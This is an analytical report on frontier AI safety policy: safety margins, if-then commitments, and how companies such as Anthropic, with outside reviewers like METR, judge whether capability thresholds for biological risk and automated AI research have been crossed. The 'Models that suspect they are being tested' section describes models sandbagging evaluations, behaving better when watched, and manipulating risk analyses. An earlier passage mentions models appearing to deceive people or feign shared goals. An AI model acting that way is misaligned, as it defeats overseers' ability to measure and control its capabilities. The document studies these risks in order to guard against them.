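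OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's earlier framework also had a medium level, which its o1-preview model reached, but OpenAI removed that level in the 2025 version. High can serve as a warning that Critical is approaching, but the distance between them varies by subject and OpenAI doesn't state how large it is.

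OpenAI also promises not to release a High model until it has adequate safeguards. Delaying release gives the company more time to prepare, which can replace part of the margin for dangers that come from public use. Delay doesn't help if thieves can steal the model or if the model can cause harm inside the company, so OpenAI requires security controls while developing High models and fuller safeguards while developing Critical ones.

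### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice explicitly covers both safety margins and forecasts. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The rule, as METR quotes it, sets no minimum distance to that tier, so one just above the model's present ability would qualify.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies must set a safety margin that allows for gaps in their tests and the chance that people will get around their safeguards. They must also consider forecasts of technical progress. METR's (2025) template, based mainly on the Code, includes a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". Companies can give these estimates as ranges or probability distributions rather than single dates. A company could use a range of dates and its own lead times to calculate when to start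 work on the next tier's safeguards.

A margin also depends on how much risk the company will accept. The fisheries rule allows a 5% chance of error, but AI companies rarely give a comparable figure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They scored twelve company policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and the median overall score was 18%.

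### The cost of a wide margin

A wider margin means activating safeguards earlier, so any burden they impose lasts longer. Suppose an active safeguard slows research, causing a loss of 3 units a year, and activating it late would cause a loss of 100 units. Doubling the margin to allow for measurement error brings activation forward by 129 days, which adds a loss of about 1 unit. Without that allowance, a developer whose estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low could have a 50% chance of being late, assuming the model passed the action level just after a test. For a model measured as precisely as Claude Opus 4.5, the allowance reduces that chance to about 5%, which reduces the expected loss by up to 45 units. The wider margin is worth having unless the safeguard causes a loss of more than about 130 units a year, as a long halt to development might.

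False alarms add to the drawbacks of a safety margin. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with the length of real tasks that models complete inside companies. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a threshold depends on messy real-world work, a developer relying on such projections could act almost two years too early at the current doubling time. The gap may be much smaller for hacking and other tasks with clear goals, which resemble the benchmarks more closely, so applying the same correction to every threshold would be dangerous.

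Early triggers also put pressure on companies to redefine their thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to replicate itself and adapt without help would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, but would instead prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company has also revised its automated research threshold several times. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant or slowing.

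Such changes can be reasonable. Anthropic argued that a constant pace might continue, whereas the threshold was meant to identify progress that would speed up further progress. The company still declared in November, after the revision, that it had met the threshold. But a developer has a reason to find fault with a definition that would require an expensive safeguard. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes and the reasons for them, which Stelling and colleagues point out outsiders need to distinguish improvement from retreat. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

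A developer can reduce this pressure by giving each safeguard its own margin instead of activating all of them at once. Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards. In the 160-hour example, a company could start a nine-month hiring and testing programme at 11 hours. It could wait until 42 hours to start introducing a disruptive restriction that takes one month to put in place, if its tests could measure that high. An early false alarm would then trigger only preparation, much of which the company would probably need later anyway.

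## Writing commitments that take effect when a threshold is crossed

A safety margin is useful only if somebody has to act when a model reaches it. An if-then commitment creates that duty. It is a promise or rule that specified safeguards must be in place if a model has a specified capability, whatever the date. Such commitments are a key part of AI developers' frontier safety policies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

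### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He joined Anthropic the following year. The paper's main example is a model that could advise people on making chemical or biological weapons as well as a human expert could.

Karnofsky calls the threshold a tripwire capability. An AI reaches it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

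In the ideal test, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, with and without the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could give participants safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model, see where novices need the most help, and turn the conversations into automated test questions. The cheapest test is a quiz on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on it is unlikely to give useful help, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model would, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through the work.

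*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore adds "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. If a model passes them, no practical test can show that it lacks the capability, so its developer should arguably assume the model has it.

A developer whose model has this capability must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the weights. If the developer can't do both, Karnofsky says it should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed that the threshold was near.

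### Why people who disagree about dates can agree

People who expect this capability soon can support the commitment because it should bring important safeguards soon, and so can people who expect it much later or never, because they expect the commitment to require little more than testing. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) makes the same argument. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, says such policies let people "sidestep" the dispute about the speed of progress and discuss particular dangers instead.

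Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100. One person estimates a 50% chance that the threshold will be crossed within the planning window, and another estimates 5%. Under the cost-loss rule, the first should adopt the safeguard now and the second should not. With an if-then commitment, they pay the 10 units only if the threshold is crossed, and they then avoid the loss of 100. The expected gain is 45 units for the first person and 4.5 for the second, so both should accept the commitment if testing costs less than 4.5 units.

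This calculation assumes that tests will detect the crossing, that the safeguard will be ready in time, and that the two people agree on what would be dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that the approach may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent, because no test can completely rule out a capability. If the safeguard needs years of preparation, somebody has to pay for that before the threshold is crossed, so the two people will have to argue about dates again.

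### Choosing the trigger

A trigger can be based on computing power, capability, incidents or estimated risk. Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can predict it before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but the government revoked its federal AI safety requirements in January 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A government could also limit how many AI chips one organisation holds, which *AI breakout time* lists as a way to enforce a pause. However, computing power is a poor guide to danger, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using it only to identify models that need closer examination.

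They recommend capability as the main trigger for safeguards, because it is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to assess than risk itself. A capability test can also give a warning before anyone is harmed. But good tests are hard to build. Painter describes METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that would occupy an expert for eight hours. By early 2025, models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. For automated AI research, he suggests companies may need triggers based on how much their own staff use AI, or on incident reports.

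An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and it can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for. But by then the harm may already have happened. Incident triggers suit dangers that start small, such as fraud, where banks can improve their detection after the first cases. They are a poor choice for biological weapons, because the first incident could be catastrophic.

Estimated risk is closest to what people care about, and it lets them compare different dangers on one scale. Other industries already use it. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

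The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of epidemic risk spanned an even wider range than the 100-fold gap between those two nuclear limits. With similar limits for AI, one reasonable forecaster could put a model above both limits while another put the same model below both. A company could also produce low estimates to avoid the consequences of exceeding a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk limits mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A developer would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a model could cause harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would become too high.

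These triggers work best together. Computing power can determine which models to test, capability can trigger the safeguards, and incidents can serve as a backup trigger in case the tests miss something.

### The parts of a commitment

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of an RSP: capability limits, protections, evaluations, a response if protections aren't ready, and accountability. A commitment that outsiders can enforce also needs deadlines, named decision-makers, and narrow exceptions.

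It is easy to make a promise without specifying how it would take effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion, how quickly it would stop, or whether anyone outside it would have a say.

It matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, because admitting a crossing can have serious consequences for a company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Rules for review matter too. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any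 time. When another called it misleading to present Anthropic's move away from unilateral pauses as a natural revision, Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. A notice period allows changes but stops a company from weakening a rule just as the rule is about to apply.

This draft applies those principles to the weapons example. The numbers are illustrative.

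| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model matches the median expert on an agreed written test, and no controlled trial has ruled out that it raises novices' success at agreed laboratory tasks by 10 percentage points or more. |
| Action | The company withholds the model from release and lets only staff working on safeguards use it. This continues until red-teamers fail to get weapons advice from it and its weights are secure against terrorist groups. |
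| Deadline | The company restricts access within 7 days of the written test. |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator, whom the company cannot dismiss during testing, declares whether the model meets the trigger. |
| Who checks | A separate auditor confirms that the safeguards work and publishes a summary. |
| Exceptions | The board may allow release if another developer has made an equally capable model available without these safeguards. It must publish its reasons, inform the government, keep every safeguard that is ready, and renew the decision every 90 days. |
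| Review | The company reviews the tests every six months. It gives 90 days' public notice of any change that weakens the commitment, and the change does not apply to existing models. |

The laboratory tasks should be easier than making a weapon, which leaves a safety margin.

### Testing the draft

Suppose a model passes the written test and the evaluator runs a trial with 153 novices, the number in Parry and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models. The success rate is 25% with the model and 5% without it. If the two groups are about equal in size, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 9 to 31 percentage points. A rule that took effect only on proof of a 10-point increase would narrowly fail to apply, even though the best estimate is 20 points. The draft instead requires proof that the increase is smaller than 10 points, so the company has to withhold the model.

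This clear crossing also shows a flaw in the draft, because the weights already exist when the model takes the test and the company can't build strong security in seven days. METR recommends having that security before building such a model. The draft therefore also needs to say that the company will not train a model it expects to meet the trigger until the security is in place. This commitment requires the company to forecast the model's capabilities.

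Now suppose 10% of novices succeed with the model and 6% without it. The interval runs from about −5 to 13 points, so the trial doesn't show whether the model helps. Under the draft, the company still has to withhold the model, but it can pay for a larger trial. With four times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 0 to 8 points, and the company could release the model.

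Evidence about whether a threshold has been crossed can stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, Karnofsky reports. Acting on an ambiguous result makes sense if the action imposes a fairly small burden, like running a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. A long halt to development has a much higher break-even probability, so a commitment to one should require stronger evidence.

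Finally, suppose a competitor publishes the weights of an equally capable model without effective safeguards. Terrorists could then use that model, so withholding the company's own would do little to prevent this particular danger, and the draft's exception applies. It does not apply if the competitor merely seems close to building such a model. Karnofsky's 2024 paper suggests a looser exception for cases where a competitor outside the commitment is "close to building more capable models than ours". When several companies are only months apart, most of them could use the looser exception most of the time.

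METR's original exception was stricter in some ways. A company first had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Painter thinks developers are very likely to feel pressure from competitors to break their limits. He hopes that if several of them openly say so, governments will impose the limits on everyone. Karnofsky has since become doubtful, because if the evidence is ambiguous, such an announcement may not alarm anyone. The draft's exception would still provide some protection in that case, because the company would have to keep the safeguards that are ready.

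### Why a forecast is still needed

A trigger can replace a date only if the safeguard can be ready in time. Suppose a safeguard takes 20 months to prepare, as ASL-3 did, and the trigger comes six months before the company wants to release the model. If the company hasn't started preparing by then, it must either delay the release by 14 months or break its promise.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper therefore recommends a roadmap in which a company estimates when its models will have the tripwire capability, then gives its teams enough people and money to have the safeguards ready by then. The estimate can be very rough. Suppose each month of delay loses 1 unit of value, and starting now uses 1 extra unit but avoids the whole 14-month wait. Starting now is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the safeguard that soon is above about 7%. Forecasters whose median dates differ by a decade may all put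 the chance above 7%.

The promise to delay becomes less believable as the wait gets longer. In 2026, Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers within two years unless it paused, potentially for years, or restricted its work about as severely. That February, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. Small developers have a similar problem even with less demanding security. Painter mentions companies with fewer than 30 employees that might have to stop all other work to put it in place.

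Delay also applies only to the company's own models. It doesn't give a government more time to get every DNA supplier screening orders before any developer's model can help make a weapon. The government has to choose a start date based on a forecast and a lead time.

Some safeguards need no trigger. Karnofsky points out that developers can adopt a quick, cheap measure as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, if the measure can reduce that risk to a low level.

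### Do such commitments postpone action?

Critics argue that if-then commitments give companies and governments an excuse to wait. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's 2026 post, recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to persuade policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that they should slow it directly, while others preferred to seek conditional promises. In the critic's view, most of the available money and talent went to the second plan.

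Supporters of "retroactive if-then commitments" go further and argue that past triggers have already been met. People in 2020 would probably have considered it a reason to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals, and models have since done this. Supporters say companies should now do what they would have promised then, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and those safeguards are in place. They hold this view even if some cases are disputed, because they think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause.

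This is a useful check on whether people have lowered their standards as each danger became familiar. But people can easily invent a past commitment in hindsight, and a behaviour that sounded alarming in 2020 may have turned out to be manageable. The pause would also have no clear end, since researchers might never agree.

The argument is stronger when it uses conditions that people wrote down. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if AI could automate AI research and quickly bring about systems capable of causing human extinction. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, based on models it expects to build. That month Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI. METR's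 suggestion was an illustration, so Anthropic did not break a promise by rejecting it. But the suggestion shows that people who took the danger seriously in 2023 thought a pause might be the right response.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues against waiting for any further trigger and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan is also conditional, but its trigger would restart development instead of stopping it.

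Karnofsky replies that calls for an immediate pause have had even less political success than conditional promises. He also notes that much of the most promising AI regulation requires companies to have something like a frontier safety policy. But he concedes that no law comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

Supporters also say that the commitments lead to action well before the trigger. Painter has seen such commitments increase hiring and spending on security and safety, because executives realise that unfinished safeguards could delay their most advanced models. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of preparing ASL-3 in time. Karnofsky believes that without its commitments, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks for the most dangerous uses.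 Painter and Karnofsky both helped develop these policies, so they are not neutral, but Anthropic did build the safeguards.

The next level of safeguards had much less effect on Anthropic's work. Karnofsky found its goals so "daunting and abstract" that the earlier urgency disappeared, and staff had to choose between long shots and gradual improvements. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. For a safeguard that is years away, a company could therefore commit to intermediate steps with their own deadlines, such as a finished design or a working prototype.

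## Recognising that a threshold has been crossed

An if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody concludes that a model has reached the threshold. That judgement can be wrong in two ways. In a missed crossing, the model has the capability but its developer decides that it doesn't, and leaves the safeguards off. In a false alarm, the developer activates safeguards that the model doesn't need. Better tests reduce both errors, but with any given test a developer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

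### How sure a developer needs to be

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, given all the evidence. If a false alarm costs A and a missed crossing costs M, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The developer should therefore act when:

p > A ÷ (A + M)

Suppose a safeguard works immediately, costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the model has crossed the threshold. A false alarm wastes 5 units. A missed crossing costs a net 95, which is the loss of 100 minus the 5 saved on the safeguard. The break-even probability of a crossing is therefore 5%, the same as under the cost-loss rule, so the developer should act unless it is at least 95% sure that the model is below the threshold. A safeguard that cost 60 units would have a break-even probability of 60%, so evidence that justifies the cheaper safeguard may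 not justify this one.

A test is useful if it moves p across the break-even point. Suppose p, the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, is 20% before testing, and a quick test flags 90% of models that have crossed it and 30% of those that haven't. A flag raises p to 43%, and a clear result lowers it to about 3%. The result therefore determines whether the 5-unit safeguard is justified. Even a flag can't justify the 60-unit measure, which would need a test with fewer false alarms.

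### Biological risk at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The quickest tests ask a model questions about biology. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that its models passed most of the quick and easy tests. This left it in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.

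A test that nearly every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them. If the test in the example flagged every model that had crossed the threshold and 90% of those that hadn't, a flag would raise p from 20% to only 22%.

Laboratory trials are more realistic, because people attempt real tasks with and without a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive trial with ambiguous results. Such trials often have too few participants to settle the question. In the trial of 153 novices that Parry and colleagues used, 5.2% succeeded with language models and 6.6% without, which is roughly four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. The 95% interval for the models' effect then runs very roughly from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. The trial was good evidence against the 15-point rise that forecasters had expected, but the models could still have nearly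 doubled the success rate.

Trials are also slow, and Anthropic says that more powerful models are available by the time one ends. A trial of an older model can still confirm that the threshold has been crossed, since newer models will probably help novices at least as much, but it can't rule out that a newer model has crossed it. Researchers could run a trial continuously and give each new group of participants the latest model, although fewer people would then test each one.

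Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without waiting for the trial, and later called the costs to the company reasonable. Nobody knows whether the activation was a false alarm, but it was a sensible choice if the safeguards cost little compared with a biological attack, because their break-even probability was then low. The evidence was still ambiguous in February 2026, so waiting for proof would have left the models without the safeguards for at least nine months.

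The ambiguity did more damage to Anthropic's wider plan, which was to use the crossing of a threshold to help persuade governments and other developers to act too. The company's own uncertainty left it with what it described as a weak case for action across the industry. The evidence that led it to restrict its own models was not strong enough to convince others to accept similar burdens.

### What counts as automated AI research

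Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which is called "dramatic acceleration".

A doubled pace means two years of ordinary progress in one, so effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year would grow 81-fold. The company has to compare the pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

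These conditions leave a lot to judgement. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof for the cause, but the policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be before it "expects" a doubling. Someone who thinks a doubling has a 40% chance could reasonably say either that they expect one or that they don't. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From the August report to METR's review

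Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

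In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under double, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double.

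METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR argued in its November review that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. It also thought the public version had understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than any reasonable estimate of the measurement error, so "less than 2" was misleading about how close the models were to the threshold.

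Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. That is compatible with METR's conclusion, because someone who put the chance at 30% would call a crossing plausible and still think it probably hadn't happened. A 30% chance would be enough to justify the 5-unit safeguard but not the 60-unit measure, so a vote on whether the threshold has probably been crossed isn't enough to decide what to do.

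### METR's wider assessment

METR published a broader study of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

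The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Fitting a skewed bell curve to those figures gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

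Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR considered for why the ratio was lower, at 1.4, across all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the acceleration look larger. This possibility matters for the threshold because METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with its fastest sustained pace.

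METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Most of the team supported the overall estimate of about double the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times that pace.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR quotes the company as saying that confidential details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

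Cotra drew a stronger conclusion from the public findings, writing on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra's conclusion doesn't directly contradict the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging the position in mid-July and Cotra was using data up to October. But it depends on METR's comparison period being as demanding as the one in Anthropic's policy.

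### The November determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was the first of three filings in sixteen days. Zinner compared their wording:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
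| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last filing also dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The filing doesn't conflict with the system card, which assesses a single model. The determination is a forecast, not an observation that the threshold has been crossed.

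A forecast can give a company time to prepare, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those would have missed it.

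### Lagging indicators

Benchmark trends are a lagging indicator, meaning they show a change only after it has happened. Researchers must make an improvement, train a model that uses it, and test that model before the improvement appears in a score. One high score could also be luck, so it takes several models to establish a new trend.

Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month and its scores have a typical error of two points, and then the pace doubles. After four months of faster research, the newest model scores four points above the old trend, which is twice the typical error. If it takes another three months to train and test that model, the company notices the change seven months after it began. By then it has made as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old rate.

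Leading indicators give earlier signs but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used economic models to infer that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

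Staff can also estimate how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to finish, so anyone who compared that 12 directly with the policy's factor of 2 would declare a crossing much too early.

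A company can use early signs and benchmark trends for different purposes. It could respond to a jump in the amount of merged code by testing more often and preparing safeguards, but wait for benchmark scores before imposing anything very costly.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Sandbagging makes a developer more likely to miss that a threshold has been crossed. Unusually good behaviour can make a developer underestimate the risk from a capability, although it doesn't hide the capability itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

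Even occasional sandbagging can make a reassuring result much less useful. In the earlier example, a clear result on the quick test lowered the chance of a crossing from 20% to about 3%. Suppose a quarter of the models that had crossed the threshold would hide their ability well enough to avoid a flag. The test would then detect 67.5% of crossings instead of 90%, and a clear result would lower the chance only to about 10%. The developer should still activate the cheap safeguard after a clear result, because 10% is above the 5% needed for it.

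Records of ordinary work are a useful check on test results, because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. If a model scores poorly on research tests while the company's staff rely on it for difficult research, the testers should doubt their result. This check works better for automated research than for biology, where a developer can't wait to see whether customers use the model to make biological weapons.

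Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, because a model could then manipulate the analysis as well as the test. People would need to check the underlying data themselves or with independent systems.

### Models that outsiders don't know about

An AI model is likely to cross a threshold inside a company before the public can use it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best released model and that it did not plan to release. Someone who tracked only product launches would have underestimated how capable the most advanced AI was.

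Unreleased models also change the measured trend. Including them makes it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one sudden improvement with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a sceptic could argue this from the public models alone. The latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

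Anthropic's disclosure rules help, but they depend on the company's judgement. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Its regular reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it mistakenly decides that a less autonomous model adds little risk, it may not have to disclose that model. A rule that required disclosure whenever most employees gained access to a new model would not depend on the company's assessment of risk.

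### Using several indicators

Suppose three indicators each miss 30% of crossings and each give a false alarm for 10% of models that haven't crossed. If their errors are independent, the company can choose between these rules:

| Rule | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one particular indicator | 30% | 10% |
| Act if any of the three gives a warning | 3% | 27% |
| Act if at least two give a warning | 22% | 3% |

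If a safeguard imposes little burden, a company can adopt it after a warning from any one indicator; otherwise, it is better to wait for two. Real indicators share some errors, so combining them will help less than it would if their errors were independent. For example, three benchmarks would all be wrong if the model recognised all three as tests. A company would do better to combine a benchmark trend with staff records and a controlled trial. METR similarly recommended in its May review that Anthropic improve its survey and report other evidence that could give earlier signs of progress.

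### Giving outsiders access

An outside evaluator with private data can notice when a company's public summary is too reassuring, as METR did with the August report. The terms of access determine how much the evaluator can find and tell others. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions. For the November studies, METR had much more data and the right to disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions, though it did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

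Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. If Anthropic missed a crossing, the policy would therefore not require the review that might reveal it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can request a review at any time, and Anthropic has commissioned voluntary ones. Reviews on a fixed schedule would be more dependable because they would happen whatever the company believed about its models.

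An evaluator with access to only one company also can't tell whether another has crossed a threshold first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A similar exercise could compare how much AI is speeding up research at each company, if all four agreed to share the data. Mowshowitz favours compelling companies to disclose, and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's full evidence.

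### A rule for ambiguous results

A company should set a rule for treating ambiguous results before it has one. Otherwise, it could choose whichever analysis gives the answer it wants. METR's alternative analyses for AECI, for example, gave results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. The rule should specify the data, the comparison period and who makes the judgement.

The company should also specify which end of the uncertainty range it will use. For a cheap safeguard, it could act unless the whole 95% interval is below the threshold. For a very expensive measure, it could wait until the whole interval is above it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the policy's factor of 2, so under this rule Anthropic would introduce cheap safeguards, such as better records of what its AI systems do, but would not yet take the most expensive measures. That interval implies a roughly 40% chance that the true factor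 is above 2. If the break-even probability for the expensive measures were lower than that, the company should not require the whole interval to be above the threshold before taking them.

A company also needs a deadline for resolving ambiguous cases. It could give itself 90 days to collect more evidence, then activate the safeguard unless the chance of a crossing had fallen below the break-even probability. The deadline would stay the same if a newer model appeared, so that a series of new models could not postpone the decision indefinitely. The company could remove the safeguard later if a good trial of its current models brought the probability below that level.

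## Keeping commitments once they are triggered

Once a company accepts that its model may have crossed a threshold, it still has to keep its promise, which may have become difficult by then. Anthropic kept its first major commitment of this kind when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The next set of safeguards would have been much harder to put in place, and the company changed its policy before any model required them.

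### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI, compares this version with the earlier ones. The table summarises the main changes.

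| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
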